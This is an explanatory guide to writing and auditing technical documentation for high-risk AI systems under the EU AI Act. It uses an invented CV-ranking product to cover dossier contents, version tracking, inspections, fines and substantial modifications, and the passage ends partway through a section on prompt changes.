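# Technical documentation of AI systems for audit: failure modes, human oversight and matching the deployed version

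## What a technical dossier is and who reads it

A technical dossier is the full set of technical documents that a provider keeps on an AI system to show that it meets its requirements. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has another firm develop it, and supplies it under its own name. Makers of medical devices, lifts and toys have long had to keep a technical file for regulators in the European Union, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 extends the practice to AI.

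Article 11 of the Act (European Commission online edition) requires a dossier, which it calls "technical documentation", for each *high-risk* system, meaning one whose use could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The dossier has to demonstrate that the system complies with the law and give authorities and outside assessors enough information to judge compliance for themselves. A page of good test scores might pass as a demonstration, but assessors also need the test data and the method to be able to reach a different conclusion from the provider's.

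The provider must draw up the dossier before the system goes on sale or into use, and keep it up to date. Annex IV to the Act lists the minimum contents. Smaller companies may give the same elements on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and outside assessors must accept. If the AI is part of a product that already needs a technical file under certain EU safety laws, the provider writes one dossier for both sets of rules.

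In an invented example, a small software company, the *provider*, sells employers version 2.3 of a CV-ranking system. The company has no language model of its own, so its software sends each CV to a model that another firm hosts. The company has added a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request), a retrieval index (a searchable store of job descriptions and hiring criteria from which the software pulls relevant passages), a filter that removes names and birth dates from the CVs, and a score threshold. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and those who reach the threshold of 60 go on the recruiter's shortlist. An employer that uses the system for its own hiring is a *deployer*.

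Ranking job applicants counts as high-risk under the AI Act, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. The high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys, as the National Law Review reports. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cobalt, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed both. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the first of the original dates. One reason for the delay was missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service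 updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A provider that starts its dossier now is therefore working mostly from the legal text. The same is true of many providers outside the EU, because the Act also covers them if people in the Union use their systems' output, according to the marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

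### Manuals, model cards and working notes

The deployer receives a user manual, called *instructions for use* in the Act. Its contents overlap heavily with the dossier's. *Article 13*, in the Commission's edition, requires the manual to cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, the human oversight measures, any changes the provider planned in advance, and the system's expected lifetime and maintenance.

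The two documents differ because their readers have different tasks. A recruiter needs to know that the threshold is 60, what a score of 58 means and when to distrust it. An auditor needs to know why 60 was chosen, how the shortlist changed at 50 and at 70, which CVs the company tested and who approved the figure. Article 13 requires information to be "concise" as well as complete, and a manual containing all this evidence would be of little use to a recruiter with forty applications to review.

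The manual and the dossier also have to agree. *Article 3* of the Act, in the Commission's edition, defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the CV company's brochure recommends the tool for internal promotions but every test in the dossier used outside applicants, an auditor can find the mismatch without running the software.

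A *model card* is a short document, usually public, that describes a model's uses, performance and limits. The firm that hosts the language model may well publish one, and the CV company can put a copy in its dossier. But the host's staff wrote it without knowing the company's prompt, filter or threshold, so it can support only part of the case. A card's title is also an unreliable guide to what it covers. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents to see how people use "model" and "system". They note that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4, and that Anthropic made the same switch at Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the title "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document describes product-level safety filtering.

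Developers' own notes, such as commit messages, experiment logs and chat threads, often contain details that no formal document does, for instance that an engineer tried a threshold of 70, saw that it removed most career-changers and went back to 60. An auditor may want to see that record, and the provider can attach it. But engineers write such notes for colleagues who already know the project, and don't mark which ideas were adopted and which were abandoned. Handing over the whole archive would hardly satisfy Article 11, which requires a "clear and comprehensive form".

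### The readers

The provider's internal auditor usually reads the dossier first and has the best access, since he or she can ask the engineers directly. The Act's definitions do not include this role, which comes from ordinary company practice. Its weakness is that the auditor works for the same company as the people who wrote the dossier.

Before release, the system must undergo a *conformity assessment*, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The provider does this itself for some systems, while others go to a *notified body*, an outside certification body that a national authority has formally designated and notified for the work under EU law. Its assessors can test and inspect the system as well as read about it, but they have no prior knowledge of it and rely on the dossier to learn what there is to test.

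A *market surveillance authority* is the national regulator that polices products already on the market. Its officials may open the dossier long after release, perhaps because a rejected applicant has complained, and their inspection powers go beyond reading it. They may want to know how the system worked on a particular day. If the complaint concerns a decision from last March, a dossier that accurately describes today's system is of limited help.

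The deployer usually sees no part of the dossier except the instructions for use. *Article 26*, in the Commission's edition, sets out the deployer's own duties. An employer using the CV system must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them. If it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk of the kind the Act specifies, it must suspend use and inform the provider (or distributor) and the authority.

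An employer can do most of this only as well as the instructions allow. Suppose the company's engineers have found that the system underrates CVs that list jobs by skill rather than by date. If they record the problem in the dossier but leave it out of the manual, the auditor will know about it but the recruiter who handles the CVs won't. So an auditor should read the dossier and the manual side by side and check whether the people who have to deal with each known problem have been told about it.

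### Two separate questions

An auditor reading the dossier for version 2.3 has to find out whether the system it describes is acceptable and whether the employer is running that same system.

Whether the documented system is acceptable and whether it matches the running one are separate questions. The dossier might contain careful tests, a frank list of faults and a sensible oversight plan, but describe a system that the company altered last week by rewriting the prompt. Or it might match the running system in every setting and show that its filter misses names in Greek or Arabic script. To judge acceptability, auditors weigh test results, *failure modes* (specific ways in which the system can go wrong, and the conditions that cause them) and the arrangements for human oversight, and competent auditors may disagree about the result. *Version correspondence*, the match between the documented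 system and the one running now or on the date under inspection, is a question of fact. Checking it is easy to neglect because it therefore looks like clerical work, but every other finding in the audit depends on it.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, describe the same dependence as a "chain of custody", a term from the handling of criminal evidence. Safety evaluations, published system cards and duties to monitor a system after release all depend on someone being able to link the model that evaluators tested to the one users now have. Abraham and Bucknall add that most governance frameworks do not clearly specify when a change after release calls for disclosure or a new evaluation.

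### More than a model

Matching documentation to the deployed version is harder because an AI system is more than a model. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further parts, such as a user interface.

Sun and colleagues propose a finer division, in which a part belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model's weights meet both conditions, as does a small trained add-on that fine-tunes a larger model. A system prompt, a retrieval database and the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, do not. The CV company's filter lies outside the model if it finds names with fixed rules, but it contains a model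 of its own if the company trained it to recognise names. The precise architecture also counts as part of the model, because the parameters compute nothing without it.

The definitions from Sun and colleagues are a proposal and leave some cases open, such as whether the data behind a retrieval system is always part of the system. An auditor can avoid much of that dispute by asking about the *configuration*, which is everything that shapes the system's behaviour, including model weights, prompts, retrieval data, filters, thresholds, settings and the software that serves the model. For version 2.3 of the CV system, the configuration is the model as the host runs it, the exact wording of the prompt, the contents of the index on a given day, the filter, the threshold of 60 and the remaining settings. Changing the threshold to 70 would create a different configuration, even if the model stayed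 the same.

A Shanghai court relied on parts of this kind in a criminal case. According to Sun and colleagues, the district court in September 2025 convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app running on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model, but the court relied on what they had built around it, including their changes to the system prompt and how they had set the safety constraints. The developers have appealed, and a Chinese obscenity conviction has no authority over an EU audit, but a dossier that covered only the model would have left out that evidence.

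The model name in a dossier may refer to a *snapshot*, which is one fixed release, or an *alias*, which the host can point to a newer snapshot without changing the name. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. A name without a date can also be a snapshot. Starting with its 4.6 generation, Anthropic leaves the date out of snapshot names, and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot. An auditor therefore has to look up the host's naming rules for the relevant generation of models.

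Abraham and Bucknall report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered the alias `deepseek-chat` continuously since May 2024 while pointing it to several successive versions of the underlying model. If the CV company's software used such an alias, the host could replace the model, and the dossier would go out of date without any change to the company's own files. Researchers who compare models over time have the same problem. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of whether people now judge chatbot answers more harshly, sorted 129 model names and excluded 23 from its comparisons of fixed models because the model behind the name could change.

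Calling a snapshot removes that danger but leaves a smaller one. Anthropic commits to not changing the weights behind an existing model ID, but warns in its documentation that the surrounding infrastructure can change, including the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the logic that selects each word. Such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour under the same ID. These components are part of the configuration of any product that uses the model. The CV company can keep its own prompt, index, filter and threshold unchanged and name an exact snapshot, but it can record the host's classifier version only if the host discloses it.

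## What legal texts require the dossier to contain

The AI Act lists a dossier's minimum contents in nine items, which appear in full in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. Besides describing the configuration, the provider must explain how it built the system, justify its main design choices and describe how it will monitor the system after release. The same list applies to CV-ranking software and AI in medical devices, so the provider need only cover each item "as applicable to the relevant AI system". The table shows what the CV company would file for version 2.3.

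| Item of Annex IV | What the provider must include | What the CV company would file |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, provider's name, version and its relation to earlier ones; links to outside hardware and software; versions of relevant software and any update requirements; how customers receive the system; hardware; photographs if it is part of a physical product; user interface; instructions for use | A statement that the product ranks outside applicants by CV; what changed between 2.2 and 2.3; the connection to the host's model; a list of software versions; screenshots; the recruiter's manual |
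| 2(a)–(d). Design and development | Development steps, including any use of other firms' pre-trained models; design logic, assumptions and trade-offs; architecture and computing resources; training data, where relevant | Why the company chose this model and how it prompts it; why the threshold is 60; a diagram of the filter, index, model and threshold; training data for the filter, if the company trained one |
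| 2(e)–(h). Oversight, planned changes, tests and security | An assessment of the oversight measures needed; any predetermined changes (ones the provider described and assessed before release); test methods, data and metrics, possible discriminatory effects, and signed and dated test reports; cybersecurity measures | An analysis of what recruiters need in order to question a score; any planned adjustment of the threshold; results on sample CVs; defences against CVs that contain hidden instructions to the model |
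| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Capabilities and limitations, with accuracy overall and for specific groups; foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk; oversight measures; specifications for input data | Accuracy for career-changers and for applicants writing in a second language; known ways in which good applicants miss the shortlist; how to overrule a score; accepted file types and languages |
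| 4. Metrics | Why the performance metrics suit this system | Why the company counts qualified applicants who score below 60 as well as average agreement with recruiters |
| 5. Risk management | A detailed description of the risk management system under Article 9 | The list of risks, the measures against each and the person in charge |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes the provider has made over the system's life | A dated log from version 1.0 to 2.3 |
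| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied or, without them, a detailed description of how the system meets the requirements | Mostly the detailed description |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that the system complies | The signed declaration |
| 9. After release | The system for evaluating performance in use, including the monitoring plan | A plan to collect scores and recruiters' corrections from employers every month |

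Annex IV prescribes no length or layout, and some items overlap. For instance, 1(g) and 1(h) both cover the user interface. A provider can reasonably write the shared passage once and refer to it from the other item.

### Where failures, oversight and versions appear

Annex IV does not use the term "failure mode", and a provider can spread the relevant information across the dossier. Suppose version 2.3 gives low scores to CVs that list jobs by skill. The company would describe this under item 3, as a limitation in performance or a foreseeable unintended outcome. The scores that revealed it belong in the test reports under 2(g), and the company's response under item 5. An auditor has to connect the three entries, because no item requires the company to state in one place what triggers the problem, how often it happens and who would notice.

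The term "failure modes" does now appear elsewhere in the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties, rewrote part of Article 25, which covers cases where one firm replaces another as provider. If a recruitment agency put its own name on version 2.3 and sold it to employers, the agency would normally become the provider. The CV company would then have to give the agency sufficient documentation to assess compliance, targeted technical access, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The regulation also allows fines for breaching this duty. EU law is therefore more explicit about failure modes when one company hands a system to another than when a provider writes a dossier for the regulator.

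The dossier must cover human oversight in two places. Under 2(e) the provider assesses which measures are needed, and under item 3 it gives detailed information about the measures themselves. Both passages must cover the technical aids that help deployers interpret the output, and both refer to Article 14, which lists what overseers must be able to do. For the CV system, item 3 would describe the button that lets a recruiter overrule a score and the explanation shown beside it. Under 2(e) the company would have to explain why those are enough for a recruiter who has to review forty applications in a morning.

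Version information belongs in four places in Annex IV: 1(a) for the version number, 1(c) for the versions of "relevant software or firmware", 2(f) for predetermined changes and item 6 for changes already made. All four depend on what the provider counts as a new version. If the CV company rewrote its system prompt and went on calling the product 2.3, its entry under 1(a) would still look correct. A prompt is not obviously software, so 1(c) may not cover the edit, and item 6 covers it only if the change is "relevant", which Annex IV does not define. None of the nine items requires evidence that customers are using the system described in the dossier.

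### Could an empty or generic section pass?

A blank section would usually not meet the requirements. The CV company can leave out photographs under 1(f) because its product has no physical form, and it can write "none" under 2(f) if it planned no changes. It cannot plausibly say that item 3 doesn't apply, since every system has limits to its performance.

Generic text is harder to judge. If the company writes under item 3 only that the system may sometimes produce inaccurate results and that users should apply their own judgement, this falls short, because the item requires detailed information, including the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The provider must also identify unintended outcomes "in view of the intended purpose", so a sentence that would also suit a translation app is not enough. But if the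 company added a few accuracy figures and a remark that the tool may disadvantage applicants with unusual careers, an auditor would struggle to show that anything was missing, because item 3 does not require the provider to give the frequency, severity or triggering conditions of a failure.

The oversight items have a similar gap. "A recruiter reviews every shortlist" describes a measure, so it goes some way towards item 3. But 2(e) requires an assessment, which that sentence does not provide. A page of argument might count as one, even if the company had never watched a recruiter use the product. The sentence also does not show a weakness in the oversight. Applicants who score below 60 never reach the shortlist, so a recruiter who reviews only the shortlist cannot reverse a wrongful rejection.

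A single line such as "No relevant changes since release" may be a complete answer to item 6, but an auditor can't tell from the dossier alone whether it is true.

Point 2(g) of Annex IV is the hardest part to pad with filler, because the provider must attach test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. But Annex IV does not specify which tests to run, so if a company never tested its system on CVs written in a second language, its file of reports will show no gap.

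An auditor who finds a section with little detail therefore has to rely on Article 11's general test, which is whether the dossier lets authorities judge compliance for themselves. A section can match every phrase of Annex IV and still fail this test. No one knows yet how strictly authorities will apply it, because the duty does not bind providers of recruitment systems until December 2027.

US guidance on medical devices is more specific. In *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers submit a hazard analysis, a list of unresolved anomalies and a version history. An unresolved anomaly is a known defect that remains in the software at release. For each one, the manufacturer should describe the defect, how it was found, its effect on safety and effectiveness, and the reason for not fixing it.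 The version history is a table of dates, version numbers and changes. Its last entry should note any differences between the tested version and the released one.

A manufacturer that submits an empty list of anomalies is stating that it knows of no remaining defects, and an inspector can check this against the company's bug tracker. If the CV company used this format, it would have to list its filter's failure to remove names in Greek script. However, the format suits conventional software better than language models. The filter is specified to remove names, so missing some is clearly a defect. No specification states what score a career-changer's CV deserves, so the company could honestly leave a pattern of low scores off the list and would have to identify it in the hazard analysis instead.

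### Smaller firms and regulated products

As a small firm, the CV company could use the simplified form. Originally only small and medium-sized enterprises had this option. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended it to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown that category but face similar administrative burdens. A simplified dossier must still cover limitations, oversight and changes, presumably at less length.

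A firm that wants to simplify must use that form, but as of early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have issued it, and Article 11, in the European Commission's edition, sets no deadline. The Commission must, however, publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, which should help with item 9. It has also invited comments on a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment that certain deployers must prepare (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). A small provider that starts now has to write most of the Annex IV documentation in full and perhaps shorten it later.

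Makers of products covered by the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I must write one combined dossier. The 2026 amendments moved machinery out of Section A, so Article 11 no longer applies directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

For products that remain in Section A, the amendments allow the Commission to limit certain AI Act duties, including those in Article 11, where the product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases, so a manufacturer can't yet be certain which parts of Annex IV its combined dossier will need. This doesn't affect the CV company, because its product is high-risk under Annex III.

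### The state of harmonised standards

Item 7 would be short if the company could list harmonised standards, the technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Both the presumption and the list in item 7 cover only standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal. Standards bodies publish their standards before that happens, so an auditor who finds a standard in a dossier should also check that its reference appears in the Journal.

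The quality-management standard, still the only one when the European Parliament updated its timeline in October 2026, is of limited use for item 7. Quality management falls under Article 17, whereas item 7 requires a description concerning Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which covers matters such as data, oversight and accuracy. The CV company has to describe its own solutions for those matters in detail. It can also list other standards, such as ISO/IEC TR 24027 on bias in AI systems, but they bring no presumption of compliance.

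Because of that presumption, the people who draft the standards will have considerable influence over what auditors accept. If a standard prescribes a particular test for bias, a provider that passes it will be in a strong position even if an auditor would have preferred another test. In November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

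### Two guides with more detail

The guide to technical documentation from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), fills in much of what Annex IV leaves open. It came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements with help from officials and advisers. The guide isn't legally binding. It dates from December 2025, before the Digital Omnibus, so its quotations from Article 11 are out of date, but Annex IV did not change and the guide's item-by-item advice on it remains usable.

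The advice is most useful on versions. Item 1(a) calls for a version number, and AESIA adds that the documentation must correspond to that version "and not to another". The provider should record the name and version of every library and third-party component, along with the dates it was added and updated, and keep a history that links each version of the system to the versions of its parts. An auditor investigating a rejection from last March could then look up which filter and model the CV company was using at the time, provided the company had kept the history accurately. A provider that builds on another firm's pre-trained model should also give the model's version and a reference to its documentation, and state whether the supplier developed it with high-risk uses in mind.

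Each test record should include the date, the system version, the data version, the results and a signature. Recording the system version closes a gap in 2(g), which requires dated and signed reports but does not expressly require them to identify the version tested. A change record should include the reason for the change, test results from before and after, and the sections of the dossier that the provider revised as a result.

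AESIA explains a foreseeable unintended outcome as a result that should never occur but that the system's design makes predictable. Its example is a system for awarding public aid that refuses an eligible family because the family's details are incomplete or unlike anything in the training data. This explanation is better than the wording of item 3 because it links the wrong result to the conditions that produce it. AESIA also wants overseers to receive a description of the system's typical failures and their causes, with examples of cases it tends to get right and wrong. It calls for minimum acceptable values for accuracy and robustness, and for a way to notify people of a possible shutdown if the system can't guarantee those values.

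The guide is weaker on predetermined changes. AESIA treats 2(f) as a place to record scheduled updates and asks for the same information under item 6. In its worked example, an insurer and a bank complain that a tool for deciding promotions is too slow, and the provider speeds it up. Unless the provider had described and assessed that change before release, it belongs under item 6. Filing it under 2(f) could mislead an auditor, because whether a change was planned affects whether the Act requires a new conformity assessment.

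*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent checklist, specific to recruitment systems. It breaks Annex IV and Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 94 requirements and 488 questions. The team, which included academics in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, assumed a product much like the CV company's, which uses another firm's language model, without further training, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist.

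Generic text would not answer many of the questions Punzi and colleagues pose. Under 2(a), they ask which model and version the provider uses, whether it documents and versions its prompts, and why it chose the temperature and other settings. Under 2(b), they ask how a provider that depends on an outside service prevents changes to that service from producing inconsistent results. On oversight, they ask for tests or drills showing that overseers can detect anomalies and stop the system, and for evidence that measures against over-reliance work, neither of which a company would provide by writing only "a recruiter reviews every shortlist".

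The toolkit also contains sample evidence. To test its assumptions about which details of a CV predict good performance, a provider might run an *ablation test*, which removes one detail at a time and measures the effect on the score. The CV company could do this without access to the internals of the host's model. With an open model, it could also analyse more directly how much weight each feature carries.

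No one has yet shown that answering 488 questions produces better dossiers. Punzi and colleagues leave trials with real users to future work, and a small company might well respond to such a long list with boilerplate. The checklist also needs new references for its questions on Article 10(5), which covered using sensitive personal data to detect bias. The Digital Omnibus replaced that provision with a new Article 4a in July 2026. The questions still make sense because the conditions for providers of high-risk systems are much the same.

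### What the company can learn about the hosted model

Several of these questions concern the language model, which the CV company did not build. The Act calls such a model *general-purpose* because it can serve a wide range of tasks, and its developer has separate documentation duties under Annexes XI and XII. As Punzi and colleagues describe them, Annex XI covers the fuller record, including a detailed specification of the model, its training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. The developer gives this record only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Under Annex XII, companies that build on the model get a high-level account of the model, its development and the origin of its data.

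A voluntary code of practice for model developers adds a standard form for recording details such as intended uses, known limitations and integration requirements. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the form leaves most of the gap because it largely stays within the limits of the two annexes. Developers may also withhold trade secrets, yet the CV company remains legally responsible for showing that the finished product complies.

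The gap is wider for some parts of the dossier than for others. The company can measure how version 2.3 scores career-changers without the host's training records, by sending several hundred test CVs through the system, and report the results under 2(g) and item 3. It is much harder to explain why the model marks those applicants down, or to predict which untested groups will have the same problem. The test results also stay valid only as long as the host doesn't change the model or the surrounding software, which the company can't observe from outside.

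A contract can supply some of what the annexes do not. As amended in 2026, Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model within it to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The European Parliament and Council also made breaches of this duty subject to fines, which gives a small customer some leverage over a much larger host. The AI Office may recommend model terms for such contracts but had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote. For now the CV company has to draft its own terms. The most useful terms for the dossier would require the host to name the exact snapshot, disclose known weaknesses in judging CVs and give notice before changing the model or its safety classifiers.

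## What legal texts say about versions, changes and inspection

Suppose the CV company releases version 2.3 in January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties start to apply to providers of recruitment systems. In March the software gives an applicant a score of 57, so she misses the shortlist. In July the company rewrites the system prompt but still calls the product version 2.3. In December the applicant complains to the market surveillance authority, which opens an investigation.

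### How an inspection proceeds

The officials would probably start with the dossier. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a provider must answer a reasoned request with all the information and documentation needed to show that its system complies. *Article 74*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, goes further and gives authorities "full access", remotely where appropriate, to the documentation and to the data the provider used for training, validation and testing, as far as their task requires. The CV company could hand over its test CVs this way, but not the host's training data, which it never had.

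The officials can also request the automatic logs. Article 12, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, requires every high-risk system to be able to record events that help people spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must show the period of each use and the database searched. A CV-ranking log that gives the time, the applicant's number and the score of 57, but not the model or prompt that produced it, might therefore comply. The authority could object that a log hardly helps anyone spot a substantial modification if it doesn't record what changed. That reading seems sensible, but no court has ruled on it. The provider has to keep only the logs under its own control, so the officials may need to ask the employer for the rest.

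The authority can get access to source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and has either exhausted the tests and checks it can make from the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. The Act doesn't define source code, so it's unclear whether the term covers a system prompt, which is ordinary prose and may sit in a settings file. Officials would do better to request the prompt as documentation, which isn't subject to those conditions.

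None of this material establishes what employers are running. To find out, officials can use Regulation 2019/1020, the general EU regulation on market surveillance, which Article 74 applies to AI systems. The regulation lets them make unannounced inspections and acquire samples of a product, under a cover identity if necessary, to examine and reverse-engineer. Article 74 lets them use both powers remotely. For example, an official could open an account in the name of a small employer and submit several hundred test CVs. The scores would show how the system ranks applicants in December, with the new prompt, but would be weak evidence of how it ranked them in March.

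Under Article 20, a company that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The authority can also order correction, withdrawal or recall. For systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 gives the company at most 15 working days to comply. A missing dossier is a breach under Article 83 even if the system works well.

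Article 99, in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, sets the maximum fines. A provider that fails in its main duties, which include keeping the dossier and the logs, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum for giving an authority "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request is €7.5 million or 1%. The higher figure applies to large firms, and the lower to small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps. If the CV company has a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fines are €120,000 for the breach of duty and €40,000 for the misleading answer. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximums are €60 million and €20 million.

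Article 99 allows fines for misleading information even when nobody meant to deceive. Authorities weigh intent and negligence, among other circumstances, when they decide whether to fine and how much. So the company could be liable if an employee, by honest mistake, sent the December dossier as a description of the system that scored the applicant in March.

### The dossier on the day of the decision

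Article 11 requires the provider to keep the dossier up to date, and Article 18 requires it to keep the dossier available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Neither article makes clear whether the provider must keep every edition or only the latest. If the company overwrote the old prompt in July, its dossier would be up to date but would no longer describe the system that rejected the applicant. The list of changes might mention a new prompt without giving the old wording or its test results.

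The more convincing reading is that the provider should also keep earlier editions of the dossier. Recital 71, which AESIA quotes in its guide, links documentation to traceability and to how a system performs throughout its lifetime. A ten-year duty would also achieve little if a provider could satisfy it with a file rewritten the week before. However, Article 18's list of documents to keep includes changes approved by notified bodies but not superseded editions of the dossier. The provider can avoid this dispute by saving a dated, read-only copy of the dossier whenever the configuration changes.

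The Act defines placing on the market as the *first* time a provider makes a system available in the EU, so the ten-year period for version 2.3 would end in January 2038 even if employers were still using it. A substantial modification would start a new period, because the result counts as a new system, but it is unclear whether smaller updates would do the same. A small software company may not survive for ten years, and Article 18 leaves each member state to decide how the documents stay available if a provider goes bankrupt.

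Logs can be deleted much sooner. Article 19 sets a minimum of six months, subject to other laws such as those on data protection, so the company might delete its records of the March decision in September, three months before the complaint. The article also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which is a good reason to keep hiring records longer, since rejected applicants often take months to learn enough to complain. But the Act gives no figure above the minimum. An inspector could have a complete description of the March system and no record of what it did with this CV.

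### When a change creates a new system

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The law treats the changed system as a new one, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment.

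It can be hard to judge whether a change has "affected" compliance. Suppose the July prompt raises overall agreement with recruiters but lowers scores for applicants who write in a second language. Performance has clearly changed, but it is less clear whether compliance has. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), draws on the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general guide to EU product rules. As a rule of thumb under that guide, a change is substantial if it makes the product riskier, adds a hazard or goes beyond what the provider first assessed, and if it also requires new protective measures. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Under the guide, the provider also doesn't have to repeat tests on parts that haven't changed, so the CV company would not have to retest its name filter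 after changing the prompt.

Providers of recruitment systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The CV company would therefore decide whether its new prompt is a substantial modification and, if so, assess the modified system. No outsider has to see either decision before an inspection. The only safeguard is Article 17, which requires the company's quality management system to include a written procedure for managing modifications. An authority can check whether the company followed that procedure.

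The definition also matters for systems already on sale. Article 111 generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties applied, unless their design later changes significantly. Recital 177 treats a significant change as substantively the same as a substantial modification. If the company had released version 2.3 in 2026, it would have had an incentive to describe every later change as minor to keep the exemption.

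Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system if it remains high-risk. The deployer then needs its own dossier and conformity assessment, and the original provider must normally cooperate by supplying information and technical access. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the deployer to tell the original provider about the change. The CV company might therefore go on listing an employer as a customer for version 2.3 after that employer has legally become the provider of a modified system.

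### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider settled them in advance at the initial conformity assessment and the dossier describes them. The CV company's system doesn't learn from use, but the definition of substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, so changes the company plans at that stage should be exempt too.

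The provider has a strong incentive to describe planned changes broadly, because changes covered by the initial assessment don't need a new one. An entry such as "the company may adjust the prompt to improve results" would cover almost anything and leave an auditor very little to check. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes, the technical means of keeping the system compliant, and test reports on the changes. It doesn't specify limits or what should happen if a test fails.

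US rules on medical devices are more exact. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve *predetermined change control plans*, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without filing the new application they would otherwise need. The guidance recommends that the plan describe the specific modifications, set out a protocol for making them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, any retraining, the tests and their acceptance criteria, and how updates reach users. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

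The CV company could use the same format. Its plan might allow the threshold to move between 55 and 65 if a test on 500 CVs shows that the share of qualified career-changers who miss the shortlist rises by no more than two percentage points. It would name the person who approves the change and explain how to reverse it. But FDA staff examine a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas nobody outside the CV company would have to read its plan, so the company could set lenient limits.

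Even a careful plan covers only the system it was written for. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to others that advise on anaesthetic doses and watch for deterioration after the operation. The maker of the risk system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the makers of the other systems validated them on the old scores, so these systems may now perform worse even though they have not changed. The CV company could face the same problem if an employer feeds its scores into another hiring tool.

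### Four changes to the CV-ranking system

If the company corrects a typing error in the prompt, such as "recieve" for "receive", the law is reasonably clear that this is maintenance, and the company can record it and carry on. This assumes that the correction doesn't change the model's output, which still needs checking because small differences in wording can alter what a language model produces. Running the same test CVs before and after the correction would check this with little effort. Some typing errors also change the meaning of the prompt. If the prompt told the model to penalise gaps in employment because someone had left out the word "not", the correction could move hundreds of applicants across the threshold, and the company should treat it as a change to the scoring rules.

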